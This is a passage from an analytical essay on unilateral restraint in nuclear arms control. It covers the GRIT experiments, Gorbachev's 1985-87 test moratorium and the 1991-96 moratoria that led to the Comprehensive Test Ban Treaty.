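Psychologists have tested parts of GRIT with games in which a player can gain more by exploiting a partner, but the two together gain most by cooperating. Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner (1976), in *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation*, examined how strongly a player should retaliate before turning conciliatory. Sixty women played against a simulated opponent and could threaten it with a ten-point penalty for not cooperating. When a player imposed the penalty, the opponent retaliated with 0, 5, 10 or 20 points. The opponent then sent a series of promises to cooperate and kept them all.

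Players who had faced equal retaliation, losing ten points for ten, cooperated more in the first round of promises than those who had lost five points or 20. This supports Osgood's view that a state should combine conciliation with the ability to hit back, and it suggests that excessive retaliation can make a later offer less effective. But the opponent in the experiment never broke a promise, so the players' growing trust was justified, and the result does not show how well people recognise an opponent who intends to cheat.

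Yoder and Haynes (2020) included such opponents in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. They ran Kydd's two-round game with 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. The computer made each player peaceful or hostile and told both players the odds that the other was peaceful (one in three, one in two or two in three). In the second round, a peaceful player earned a dollar for mutual cooperation and 67 cents for exploiting a cooperative partner, while a hostile player earned 67 cents for mutual cooperation and a dollar for exploiting. A player who cooperated with an exploiter earned nothing. The first-round stakes ranged from a fifth to twice those of the second round.

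As Kydd had predicted, cooperative signals were better evidence that a player was peaceful when the stakes were higher. At the lowest stakes, peaceful players sent less than 60 per cent of these signals, little more than their share of all players. At the highest stakes they sent nearly 85 per cent. Observers also gave more weight to signals sent at higher stakes. Peaceful pairs ended up cooperating most often when the first stakes were moderate.

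Participants still cooperated much less than the model predicts. The model implies that peaceful pairs should always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and initial trust. When initial trust was lowest, these pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Yoder and Haynes see this as partial support for offensive realism, the view that states must assume the worst of each other. Initial distrust mattered a good deal, although under Kydd's theory adjusting the stakes should have overcome it.

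Undergraduates playing for a dollar are poor substitutes for a cabinet deciding on nuclear weapons. Leaders have intelligence agencies, advisers and months to think, but they also have to satisfy generals and voters. Yoder and Haynes defend using students and present the experiment as an easy first test, in which the players, unlike governments, knew every payoff and the exact odds. If people often fail to recognise a peaceful partner under those conditions, a single pledge seems unlikely to convince a hostile power of peaceful intent, though the experiment cannot show how often real governments would fail.

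### Evidence from the cold war

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the summer of 1963 as a real-life trial of Osgood's ideas and called it "the Kennedy experiment". *Strategic Reassurance* (The Diplomat, 2014) reports that after Kennedy's speech, the Soviet government printed the full text in *Izvestia* and *Pravda*, which together had 10 million readers, and stopped jamming the Voice of America's broadcast of it. Clinton St. Quarterly reports that Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production within five days, and that the two governments agreed on an emergency hotline within ten. The exchange slowed in the autumn. Etzioni argued that this was because the Soviet Union had begun to offer its own initiatives, which Washington would have had to answer while West Germany was objecting and an election year was approaching.

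The exchange was probably not a deliberate experiment. The Belfer Center says Kennedy knew Osgood's book, but McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. They could both be right, since Kennedy could have read the book without telling Bundy. But if Bundy remembered correctly, the later American steps were improvised, and the events of 1963 show at most that an exchange of concessions can speed up without a plan.

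The choice of case is a bigger problem. Etzioni picked a summer when relations improved, after a crisis had frightened both governments into wanting that. So much was happening at once that anyone looking for replies to Kennedy's speech could easily find some. A fair test would also count the offers that rivals ignored. For instance, the Soviet halt of 1958 followed several of Osgood's rules, but the United States and Britain went on testing.

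In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman examined how the United States, the Soviet Union and China treated one another between 1948 and 1989. By studying four decades, they avoided choosing a favourable episode. Studies of this kind convert reports of what governments did into scores for cooperation and hostility, then look for patterns over time. A government's own past conduct predicts what it will do next if it acts mainly from bureaucratic routine, but if it reciprocates, its rival's recent conduct improves the prediction.

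The book concludes that the three governments did reciprocate and that reciprocated cooperative initiatives improved relations. Goldstein and Freeman describe the improvement as "two steps forward, one step back". This pattern supports Osgood's advice to persist through setbacks. Including China also corrected a weakness in earlier work. In a later article, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), Goldstein and Freeman criticised most studies for concentrating on the two superpowers and found errors of measurement and specification in the research behind the debate.

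This is better evidence than events from a single summer that great powers answer cooperation with cooperation, but it concerns friendly and hostile acts in general. A trade agreement and a halt to nuclear testing can both count as cooperation, although a mistake about the testing halt is far more dangerous. The method also cannot fully rule out that two governments changed course for the same outside reason, with one acting sooner.

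A government's cooperation cannot reveal whether it is sincere, and this is the weakest point of the case for unilateral restraint. In Yoder and Haynes's experiment, hostile players cooperated most readily when the first stakes were low, and in Kydd's model a hostile state does this to exploit its rival later. Kennedy believed that the Soviet Union had done much the same between 1958 and 1961, and American officials had similar suspicions of Gorbachev in 1985. A state that follows Osgood's rules can limit its losses by keeping its early steps small, but a patient exploiter would return those steps just as a sincere government would, and wait for a larger one.

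## The Soviet testing moratorium of 1985 to 1987

From August 1985 to February 1987 the Soviet Union carried out no nuclear tests, while the United States carried out more than 20. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader in March 1985, began the moratorium alone and kept renewing it although the United States refused to join. While it lasted, it produced neither a joint moratorium nor any new legal limit on testing, as Bidgood and Revill acknowledge. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 a treaty limiting the size of underground tests took effect, 16 years after it was signed. Historians disagree about how much the moratorium contributed to these later steps.

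### From a lobby group's letter to a public pledge

The proposal came from the Center for Defense Information, a private group in Washington critical of high American arms spending. In 1984 it urged President Ronald Reagan to seek a worldwide test ban. The State Department replied on 31 December that a total ban was a "long-term objective", but that it doubted anyone could verify one and that testing kept the American deterrent credible. The group then wrote to Moscow. In April 1985 the Soviet news agency TASS announced that, at the group's urging, the Soviet Union would begin a moratorium on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*, the message the Soviet ambassador delivered to the group was more guarded, stating only that a moratorium "could" begin, "given the acceptance of other nuclear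 powers".

Gorbachev raised the matter privately in a letter to Reagan dated 10 June. Much of it attacked the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop missile defences, some of them in space. On testing, Gorbachev proposed a moratorium "as soon as possible" and new talks with Britain on a complete ban. He also wanted to bring into force two treaties that the superpowers had signed but never ratified. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, and a 1976 treaty set the same limit for explosions for peaceful purposes. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan*, George Shultz advised that at first glance the letter contained nothing particularly new. Reagan had still not answered it on 18 July, according to *Draft Presidential Letter to Gorbachev* by Jack Matlock (1985), his adviser on Soviet affairs.

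A Soviet diplomat delivered a second letter on 28 July, and Gorbachev made his pledge public the next day. *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative* (Safronchuk, 1985), circulated at the United Nations, gives the text. The Soviet Union would stop "all nuclear explosions" from 6 August until 1 January 1986, and would continue after that if the United States also stopped. The wording clearly covered civil explosions as well as weapon tests.

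### Nineteen months of renewals

The United States kept testing, so the terms of the pledge allowed the Soviet Union to resume tests after 1985. Gorbachev instead renewed the pledge in January 1986 as part of a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000. According to the National Security Archive (2016), many American officials derided the plan as propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it.

In April, a day after an American test in Nevada, the Soviet government declared itself "free from the unilateral commitment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*. But it did not test, and in May Gorbachev extended the moratorium in a speech about the Chernobyl reactor accident. In August he extended it again, to 1 January 1987, and challenged Reagan to sign a test ban at their next summit. The State Department answered that a moratorium was not in the security interests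 of the United States or its allies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. Gorbachev renewed the pledge in January 1987. The United States tested in February, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that month.

If Gorbachev had enforced his condition, the halt would have ended after five months. Waiving it weakened his threat to resume testing, but it also meant giving up far more tests. The American Energy Department counted nine Soviet tests in 1983 and 17 in 1984, excluding small explosions. At that rate, the Soviet Union would have carried out about 20 more during the 19 months of the moratorium. The extensions also seem to have made Gorbachev's position at home harder. FBIS Trends (1986), a US government analysis of Soviet media, noted that he was taking care to reassure the public and the armed forces that his arms control policies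 would not endanger the country. Extending the moratorium therefore required a fairly large sacrifice, which made it a more credible signal than the original announcement.

### Why Reagan refused

American officials remembered that the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961 after an earlier moratorium. Matlock recalled that many in the administration distrusted any moratorium without verification and were determined "never to be taken in again". Gorbachev could hardly object to the principle, since he had told Reagan in his June letter, when discussing SDI, that neither side would rely on "assurances of good intentions" about the other's weapons.

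American officials also believed that Moscow had just completed a test series. Reagan told reporters in August 1985 that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a mutual halt would stop the United States from catching up. The Soviet Union had timed a halt that way in March 1958, and the suspicion was reasonable in the first few months. It does much less to explain the American refusal to join the moratorium in the second year, when any results from the summer of 1985 were old and Soviet designers had no new test data.

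In 1985 the United States had more weapons in development than the Soviet Union. Reagan had revived the B-1 bomber in 1981 and announced plans to deploy the MX missile and to put nuclear cruise missiles on submarines. The Soviet modernisation programme, which began in the late 1970s, had slowed markedly by 1985. A halt to testing by both sides would therefore have constrained the United States more, and the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler found that Washington saw the offer as a "cynical attempt to blunt US nuclear plans".

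Some officials thought the moratorium's real target was SDI, which Reagan had resolved not to trade for cuts in Soviet weapons. Soviet papers for the 1986 Reykjavik summit show that Moscow did see a test ban as a way to hinder SDI, but they do not establish why Gorbachev began the moratorium a year earlier.

The way Gorbachev announced the halt also annoyed the White House. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, called it a "grandstand call", and Matlock thought Moscow usually published an offer as it delivered it when it expected no agreement. In August officials drafted a reply in which Reagan would express "regret and some surprise" at the publicity, although the State Department's note passing on Gorbachev's letter had described such an announcement as widely expected. Both documents are in the Reagan Library's *CHRON August 1985 (5)* (1985). Gorbachev had also made a private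 approach in June and received no answer for more than five weeks. His experience suggests that private approaches help only if the other side is prepared to reply.

A more courteous announcement would probably not have changed the American decision. About a week after the announcement, Reagan said that the United States would join a permanent ban once it could match Moscow militarily, and a spokesman quickly explained that this was no new initiative, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet*. In a directive of 23 December 1985, Reagan wrote that as long as the United States relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence, "we will have to conduct nuclear tests". The State Department had taken much the same position a year earlier, before Gorbachev came to power. The other objections strengthened the case for refusing, but even a verified and courteously presented moratorium would have conflicted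 with this position.

### The invitation to Nevada

Reagan countered by inviting Soviet experts to measure an American explosion at the Nevada test site. He had suggested such exchanges to the United Nations in September 1984, and Matlock's memorandum shows that the State Department already had instructions to prepare an invitation before Gorbachev's letter of 28 July arrived. But the administration timed the announcement to embarrass Gorbachev. After reading his letter, officials hurried to publish the invitation "as a counter to the Soviet ploy", and the White House announced it on 29 July, just before Gorbachev's own statement.

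TASS dismissed the American invitation to send a team to measure a test in Nevada as an attempt to distract attention from American "reluctance to reach agreement" on limiting and banning tests. Three days later a deputy foreign minister, Georgi Kornienko, complained that Washington had not formally answered the moratorium proposal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Await U.S. Reply on A-Tests* (1985). The Soviet objection had some merit, because the team would be helping to measure a test when its government wanted tests to stop, and its presence would suggest that only measurement remained to be settled.

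In December Gorbachev offered to let American inspectors into the Soviet Union to resolve suspicions of cheating if the United States joined the moratorium. Time reported that the offer caught the administration's attention because Moscow had refused for 25 years to let foreigners inspect its most sensitive military installations. The White House would not make inspection depend on a moratorium. Its spokesman, Larry Speakes, pointed out that the Soviets had never used the invitation they already had from the United States. "We gave them the key to the gate out in Nevada", he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites*.

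### Two different verification problems

Both governments now said they accepted inspection, but they wanted to verify different things. A state verifying a complete ban must find out whether any explosion has happened, while one verifying the Threshold Test Ban Treaty must measure an explosion both sides know about accurately enough to tell whether its yield was above 150 kilotons.

Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from the strength of the tremor, which also depends on the rock. The hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of the shock than the older, colder rock beneath the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, so an explosion of a given size looks bigger on distant instruments if it takes place in Kazakhstan. Analysts who judged Soviet tests by the Nevada scale therefore overestimated them. The Reagan administration said Moscow had probably exceeded the limit, while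 many seismologists outside government attributed the high readings to geology. Settling the dispute required access to both sites to measure an explosion at each by some independent means.

In August 1985, officials drafted a letter for Shultz to send to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, setting out how access might lead to an agreement (Reagan Library, *CHRON August 1985 (4)*, 1985). Experts would visit each other's test sites to work out better methods of monitoring. If they succeeded, Reagan would submit the treaties of 1974 and 1976 to the Senate, and the two governments would announce negotiations on a lower limit. Tests would continue throughout. In June, Gorbachev had proposed ratifying the same two treaties, so the governments agreed on more than their public argument suggested. They disagreed about whether limits on yield should come before a halt to testing or accompany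 it.

### Instruments at the test sites

Private scientists arranged seismic monitoring before the two governments did. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' test sites, and by July American scientists were taking readings near Semipalatinsk. With no Soviet tests to record, they measured background ground noise and earthquakes. Seismologists can use such data to estimate the smallest explosion a nearby station would detect. The stations had no official role and stayed only as long as the Soviet authorities wished, but they were an early case of demonstrative verification. The moratorium probably made it easier for the Soviet authorities to allow them, since foreign instruments could reveal little about Soviet warheads while none were being exploded.

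Government experts from the two countries met in Geneva six times between July 1986 and July 1987. In September 1987 the governments agreed to begin "full-scale, stage-by-stage negotiations on nuclear testing" that December, with verification of the unratified treaties as the first stage. The Soviet Union had resumed testing by then, but the talks continued.

American and Soviet teams visited each other's test sites in January 1988 to prepare the Joint Verification Experiment, which consisted of one explosion in Nevada on 17 August and one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. At each site, both countries measured the yield with equipment in the ground close to the device. The American method, called CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole a few metres from the explosion. As the shock wave spread through the rock, it crushed the cable from the bottom up. A recorder on the surface sent pulses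 down the cable and timed their return to measure how much of it was left at each moment. A larger explosion drives the shock wave outwards faster, so scientists could calculate the yield from the rate at which the cable shortened. They could then compare the result with readings from distant seismic stations and correct the scale used to convert those readings to yield at each site.

CORRTEX works only if the host announces the test and lets the visitors install their cable beforehand. It can verify that declared explosions stay under a limit but cannot detect secret ones, so it suited a government that intended to keep testing. In June 1990 the two countries signed protocols that allowed each to measure the other's larger tests on site, and both treaties entered into force that December.

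### Failure or late success

The moratorium failed to achieve its stated aim. Gorbachev wanted the United States to stop testing, but it did not cancel any tests in response. The 1990 agreement still permitted explosions of up to 150 kilotons, and its verification rules were closer to the American negotiating agenda than to the Soviet one. The American agenda also predated the moratorium, as the Reagan Library's files list two presidential directives on negotiating better test verification, dated October 1982 and February 1983.

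Bidgood and Revill nevertheless think the moratorium helped revive the subject of testing limits and so prepared the way for the experiment and the ratifications. They cite three scholarly judgements as evidence of a wider benefit. The political scientist Alan Collins argues that Soviet persistence despite American resistance "did begin to dismantle Western suspicion". Goldstein and Freeman claim more narrowly that the halt improved the Soviet image among the American public, allied governments and a few of Reagan's officials. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, credits Gorbachev's determination to resume dialogue with laying the foundation for later summits and a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but he is judging Gorbachev's diplomacy as a whole, in which the moratorium was one initiative among many.

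The documents fit Goldstein and Freeman's account best. Within weeks of the announcement, Reagan told his defence officials to look for other steps on testing that the United States could propose. In the draft letter to Shevardnadze, Shultz was to write that initiatives by both countries had brought testing "to the fore" and that they should take advantage of the momentum. When McFarlane recommended the draft reply to Gorbachev, he argued that private talks might break the deadlock over verification and that a Soviet refusal would strengthen the American position in public. The moratorium put these officials under pressure to offer something but did not persuade them to stop testing.

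Without the moratorium, the United States would probably have tested about as often and would still have invited Soviet experts to Nevada. The two countries would still have had to settle their dispute over the 150-kiloton limit. Gorbachev might also have opened the test sites for other reasons, since he accepted intrusive inspections in the 1987 missile treaty, which covered weapons unrelated to the moratorium. The timing would be harder to explain. He offered inspections in December 1985 to win American support for a halt that was about to expire, and the stations near Semipalatinsk followed within eight months. The moratorium may have brought Soviet openness about testing forward by a year or two, although nobody can show how long it would otherwise have taken.

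The moratorium achieved only modest results for the some 20 tests the Soviet Union gave up. Gorbachev evidently did not consider the method discredited, because he announced another one-year moratorium in October 1991.

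## The testing moratoria of 1991 to 1996 and the test ban treaty

Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium on 5 October 1991, and Russia took it over when the Soviet Union dissolved that December. France and the United States stopped testing in 1992. The American halt also stopped Britain, which tested in Nevada. China declared a moratorium in July 1996, and on 10 September the UN General Assembly adopted the CTBT, according to Kommersant. The five governments never agreed on this sequence, and two of them carried out a final test series while the others refrained from testing.

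### Russia and France stop first

Protest in Kazakhstan had largely ended Soviet testing before Gorbachev made his pledge. In February 1989 an underground test at Semipalatinsk leaked radioactivity, and public anger forced the authorities to shut the site, according to *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019) by Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who campaigned against testing and later worked in the Clinton White House. The Soviet Union moved its tests to the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, but after international protests it carried out only one there, on 24 October 1990.

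Gorbachev gave up much less in 1991 than in 1985, because the Soviet Union had lost its main test site and had not tested for almost a year. Bidgood and Revill report that he announced the halt as one of a long list of measures in a televised reply to American cuts in tactical nuclear weapons. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, extended the moratorium and again asked the United States to join.

President François Mitterrand suspended French tests in April 1992 and later extended the suspension. Supporters of an American halt quickly cited the Russian and French examples. In May, a member of the House of Representatives complained that Russia and France had stopped, "but not George Bush's America" (Congressional Record, 1992).

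### A moratorium written into American law

Congress considered several versions of a halt that summer. The House wanted to ban all tests for one year unless the former Soviet Union tested. The Bush administration objected that this would delay safety improvements to warheads, according to the White House's *Statement of Administration Policy*. A Senate committee proposed exempting safety tests. On 3 August Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell offered a compromise, recorded in the Congressional Record, and an amended version became law on 2 October. Descriptions of the law as a one-year moratorium fit the House bill better than the final text. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-377* (1992) has these terms:

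- The United States could not test between 30 September 1992 and 1 July 1993, a halt of nine months.
- It could then carry out up to 15 tests by 30 September 1996, with no more than five in any reporting period. Most had to be of warheads fitted with modern safety features. In each period, one could check a weapon's reliability and one could be British.
- Before any test, the president had to send Congress a report that included a plan for a worldwide ban by 30 September 1996. Congress then had 90 days to disapprove.
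- After that date the United States could not test at all "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test", which would lift the prohibition.

The senators' August draft had no exception for foreign tests. The exception in the final wording covers only foreign tests after September 1996, so earlier Chinese and French tests did not affect the permanent ban.

President George H. W. Bush signed the law reluctantly. Von Hippel (1995) recalled in *Working in the White House On Nuclear Nonproliferation and Arms Control* that its sponsors had attached it to a bill that also funded a particle accelerator in Texas, a state Bush needed in the November election. In *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993*, Bush (1992) called the testing section "highly objectionable", complained that it made American testing depend on another country's actions, and promised to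 seek new legislation.

Bush could have ended a moratorium of his own with another statement, but to end this one he would have had to defend testing in a public debate and win majorities in the two chambers that had just voted for it. The law also barred spending on any test it did not permit, so officials could not continue testing on presidential orders alone. On 19 January 1993, the day before Bush left office, his administration sent Congress a testing report without the required plan for a ban. President Bill Clinton told Congress in February that this report failed to meet most of the law's requirements and did not count towards resuming tests, according to the White House's *U.S. Policy on Nuclear Testing and a Comprehensive Test Ban* (1993).

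In Fearon's terms, the law tied the president's hands, and foreign governments could read exactly what limits it set. But it created no obligation to them, and Congress could repeal it. The prohibition would also end if another country tested. It is still in the U.S. Code (Title 10, §6121), but India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and on a plain reading India's first test lifted it.

### Fifteen permitted tests, none carried out

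Clinton had promised during his campaign to seek a test ban treaty. His officials nevertheless planned to use all 15 permitted tests first, with six for each of the two American warhead design laboratories, Livermore and Los Alamos, and three for Britain. The plan needed the approval of Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, who had no background in nuclear weapons. She refused to sign until she had heard the arguments, and invited von Hippel and other outsiders to question the laboratories.

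The law's conditions made the tests hard to justify. Safety tests were allowed only for adding a specific feature to an existing warhead. The only new feature the laboratories proposed was a less sensitive chemical explosive for submarine missile warheads, which the Navy had rejected because the extra weight could shorten the missiles' range. The president had to certify that a reliability test was vital to national security, but the laboratories had no specific doubts about any weapon. This is von Hippel's account, and he opposed the tests, but the Navy's rejection of the explosive supports it.

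Some of the other arguments were political. Sidney Drell, a physicist who had long advised the government, thought the tests were necessary to win the laboratory directors' support for a treaty, which the Senate might otherwise reject. As von Hippel remembers it, the director of a third laboratory, Sandia, then suggested that the laboratories could accept a halt if they received as much money for not testing as for testing. The Stockpile Stewardship Program grew from this suggestion. It uses computer simulation, lasers and experiments without a nuclear explosion to check ageing warheads. The White House set a minimum budget of $3.6 billion a year for the Energy Department's weapons work.

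The defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed O'Leary, but Clinton sided with her. On 3 July 1993 he extended the moratorium by 15 months. He conceded that more tests would bring some improvements in safety and reliability, but said they would also lead other nations to resume testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Adds 15 Months to Ban on Nuclear Tests*. The halt would last "as long as no other nation tests", and the Energy Department had to remain able to resume testing. The White House called this a "no first test" policy.

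Britain had no say in the decision. It had no test site of its own and could test only in Nevada, with American permission. Workers there had already prepared a British test called Icecap, which was to show whether a missile warhead would still work after the cold of space. They had drilled a hole 1,600 feet deep and hung the instruments in a tower above it when Clinton's extension stopped the test. Britain's halt is therefore weak evidence on whether restraint spreads from one government to another.

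### China tests while the others wait

In September 1993 American satellites detected preparations for a nuclear test in China, which had not pledged to stop testing. A test would break the condition that Clinton had announced two months earlier.

O'Leary advised Clinton not to threaten to resume testing. In the Department of Energy's *Memorandum for the President of the United States* (1993), dated 17 September, she wrote that a threat was unlikely to change China's plans and that a test would take six to nine months to prepare. If the United States did resume testing, she expected a "domino effect" among the other nuclear powers. Pressure on Yeltsin to test would also complicate his position at home. She recommended a public statement and direct appeals to Beijing. Von Hippel, who had just joined the White House staff, gave similar advice and sent an email through an intermediary to the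 head of China's weapons laboratory.

China tested on 5 October, although more than 20 governments had urged it not to. Clinton told the Energy Department to prepare for possible tests the next year. According to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Nuclear Testing by China* (1993), he would decide whether to test after considering warhead safety, the response to his appeal for a global moratorium, progress towards a treaty and the effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. He never ordered a test, and he extended the moratorium again in March 1994 and January 1995.

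Clinton could refuse to test without breaking his word because in July he had promised only to prepare for tests and ask Congress to approve them. Gorbachev also had not enforced his condition in 1986. Clinton had less reason than Gorbachev to enforce his, because refusing to test preserved Russia's restraint, which mattered more to American security than China's did. But China learned that it could test without provoking an American test, and von Hippel counts eight Chinese tests between October 1993 and July 1996. One took place in May 1995, days after the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had agreed to extend it indefinitely and had called on the nuclear powers to exercise "utmost restraint" in testing.

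### The French series and its critics

Jacques Chirac, who succeeded Mitterrand in May 1995, announced in June that France would carry out up to eight more tests in the South Pacific and then sign the treaty. Mitterrand had suspended testing by presidential decision, so Chirac could resume it the same way. France tested six times between September 1995 and January 1996.

The reaction was far stronger than the one to China's tests. Protesters rioted in Tahiti, and people in several countries boycotted French wine. New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to re-examine the 1974 case. The Court refused in September 1995 because its judgment had dealt with atmospheric tests and France was now testing underground. France's binding promise did not cover the new underground tests, and France had never presented its 1992 suspension as more than a policy.

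Chirac ended the series two tests short of his maximum and declared French testing over. The protests may have influenced him, although he maintained that the tests had achieved their purpose. The United States, Russia and Britain did not test in response.

### What the last tests were worth

| State | Last test | How testing ended |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | October 1990 | Protests at its sites, then Gorbachev's pledge, which Russia continued |
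| Britain | November 1991 | American halt at the Nevada site |
| United States | September 1992 | Act of Congress, then Clinton's extensions |
| France | January 1996 | Suspension from 1992, interrupted by the final series |
| China | July 1996 | Moratorium declared after its last test |

France used its final series to check a new warhead for its submarine missiles and to collect data for the computer simulations that would replace testing. China was probably working on smaller warheads for mobile missiles. It had carried out only about 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, so it gained more from each new one. While the other nuclear powers held back, both states could improve their weapons without rivals offsetting the gain through tests of their own.

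Once France and China had the results of their tests, they gained more from a ban than from further testing. A treaty would keep the larger powers from developing new designs through testing and would make it harder for states such as India to build advanced weapons. China declared its moratorium immediately after its test of 29 July 1996, when the treaty text was nearly complete. The delay did China little harm, although France's reputation had suffered considerably over a few months of testing.

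The United States also held a last test just before it stopped, on 23 September 1992, a week before the legal ban began. It gave up the 15 tests that the law allowed, but O'Leary's review had found little use for them. Only Russia had no final series, because it had already lost its main test site. The moratoria of these years are therefore weak evidence that a state will give up tests it badly wants.

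### From four pounds to zero

The Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum for arms control talks in Geneva, decided on 10 August 1993 to negotiate a test ban, according to the Clinton Presidential Library. Talks began in January 1994. One of the hardest questions was how small an explosion the treaty should prohibit, since each nuclear power wanted to keep the experiments it found useful.

In the spring of 1993 most of the American security agencies agreed to propose allowing nuclear explosions of up to one kiloton. After someone leaked the proposal to the *Washington Post*, the senators behind the 1992 law wrote a stiff letter to Clinton, and the proposal was dropped. The American negotiators instead asked to allow "hydronuclear" experiments, which are nuclear explosions that yield less energy than four pounds of TNT. In his 1995 account von Hippel accepts part of the blame, because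 he had suggested such experiments to O'Leary as a substitute for full tests.

The United States' request for an exception of four pounds, roughly two millionths of a kiloton, led other nuclear powers to ask for their own exceptions, up to a few hundred tons. Explosions of that size could have helped Israel, India and Pakistan design compact warheads for missiles. Officials from the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries told von Hippel informally that their weapon designers would accept a limit of zero more easily than one of four pounds. He thought they might be overestimating what the Americans could learn from so small an explosion.

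In the summer of 1995 the Senate debated whether to fund hydronuclear experiments, and Exon tried to remove them from a defence bill, according to the Congressional Record. On 11 August Clinton decided that the United States would support a ban on "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", according to the White House's *Statement by the President on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995). France had endorsed a zero-yield ban the day before. Clinton also promised to maintain the laboratories and improve monitoring. He said he was prepared to use the treaty's withdrawal clause and resume testing if necessary to keep the weapons safe or reliable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inching Toward Global Ban on Nuclear Testing*.

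Critics thought these safeguards inadequate. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* argued that no country could maintain a reliable stockpile without testing, so Clinton had in effect chosen "unilateral nuclear disarmament". That claim has not held up well. According to von Hippel's 2019 account, the laboratories had continued to certify every type of American warhead without a test.

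The United States still had to persuade Russia. The National Security Council's *Revised CTBT Package for Davis-Mamedov* (1995), a memorandum of 13 October, lists a draft joint statement on the treaty alongside ground rules for scientific and technical cooperation with Russia. This suggests American officials expected Russia to want help maintaining its weapons without tests, or at least reassurance about American methods. Yeltsin publicly endorsed zero yield in April 1996.

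The zero-yield standard still permits subcritical experiments, in which scientists compress plutonium with chemical explosives without producing a self-sustaining chain reaction. Schelling had expected limits based on a difference in kind to hold better than numerical limits, and the talks supported him, since governments that could not agree on a permitted yield were able to agree on zero. But the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion or mention a yield. The standard rests on what governments said during the negotiations, which leaves room for dispute about very small experiments.

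### Why 44 states must ratify

The negotiators also had to decide when the treaty would take effect. Russia, China and Britain did not want to be bound while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. The treaty therefore cannot take effect until all 44 states listed in the final text have ratified it. These states took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. The negotiators used reactors as a rough sign that a state could build a weapon. This criterion also let them include India, Pakistan and Israel, their main concern, without singling them out.

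India objected that the clause pressured it to join a treaty it did not want. It argued that the nuclear powers were banning tests they no longer needed while keeping their weapons, and it demanded a timetable for disarmament. The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so India's opposition blocked the text there in August 1996. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three.

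The vote did not change the clause, which lets any one of the 44 states block the treaty's entry into force. The moratoria did not have this weakness, because each took effect without waiting for India or any other state.

### The moratoria and the end of the Cold War

In a talk, von Hippel (2013) traced the treaty back to Gorbachev's first moratorium. He argued that the moratorium led to seismic monitoring in Kazakhstan, which ended the Soviet Union's opposition to monitoring on its territory and triggered an August 1986 House vote for a reciprocal American halt. He sees this as the start of "the march toward" the CTBT. However, he took part in the campaign he describes, and the sequence of events alone does not prove that each step caused the next.

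The later steps are better documented. The House bill of 1992 made the American halt depend on Russian restraint, and its supporters cited the Russian and French halts. The resulting law set September 1996 as the date for a worldwide ban, and Clinton adopted that goal. Without the foreign halts, Congress would have found it much harder to impose a halt on an unwilling president.

The end of the Cold War probably explains why a unilateral Soviet moratorium failed to draw in the United States in 1985 but succeeded in 1991. Gorbachev gave up much less by halting tests the second time, and Congress acted within a year. The United States also needed fewer tests by then. In the Senate debate of August 1992, Bennett Johnston of Louisiana said that only four or five were planned that year, nearly all for safety. The weakening Soviet government, meanwhile, could no longer overrule protesters in Kazakhstan.

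But the end of the Cold War did not by itself stop American testing. Nine months after the Soviet Union dissolved, Bush still wanted a small number of tests "regardless of the actions of other countries", and in 1993 Clinton's officials planned 15 tests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave Clinton another reason to reject them. Its members were to decide in 1995 whether to extend it indefinitely, and many states without nuclear weapons wanted a test ban in return. The treaty itself had set that deadline, independently of the moratoria.

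For France and China, the prospect of a treaty influenced decisions about testing more than the reverse. Both tested because they expected a treaty soon, and stopped once they had what they wanted from the tests.

The moratoria probably mattered most for timing. They allowed the talks to start in January 1994 with four of the five nuclear powers already refraining from tests. Republicans, many of whom distrusted a test ban, won control of Congress that November. If Clinton had spent 1993 and 1994 carrying out his 15 tests, he would have had less to offer other governments and weaker support at home when he asked for a treaty.

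## The testing moratoria since 1996

Only India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out acknowledged nuclear tests in the 30 years after the CTBT opened for signature, and each later announced its own halt to testing.

### India, Pakistan and North Korea

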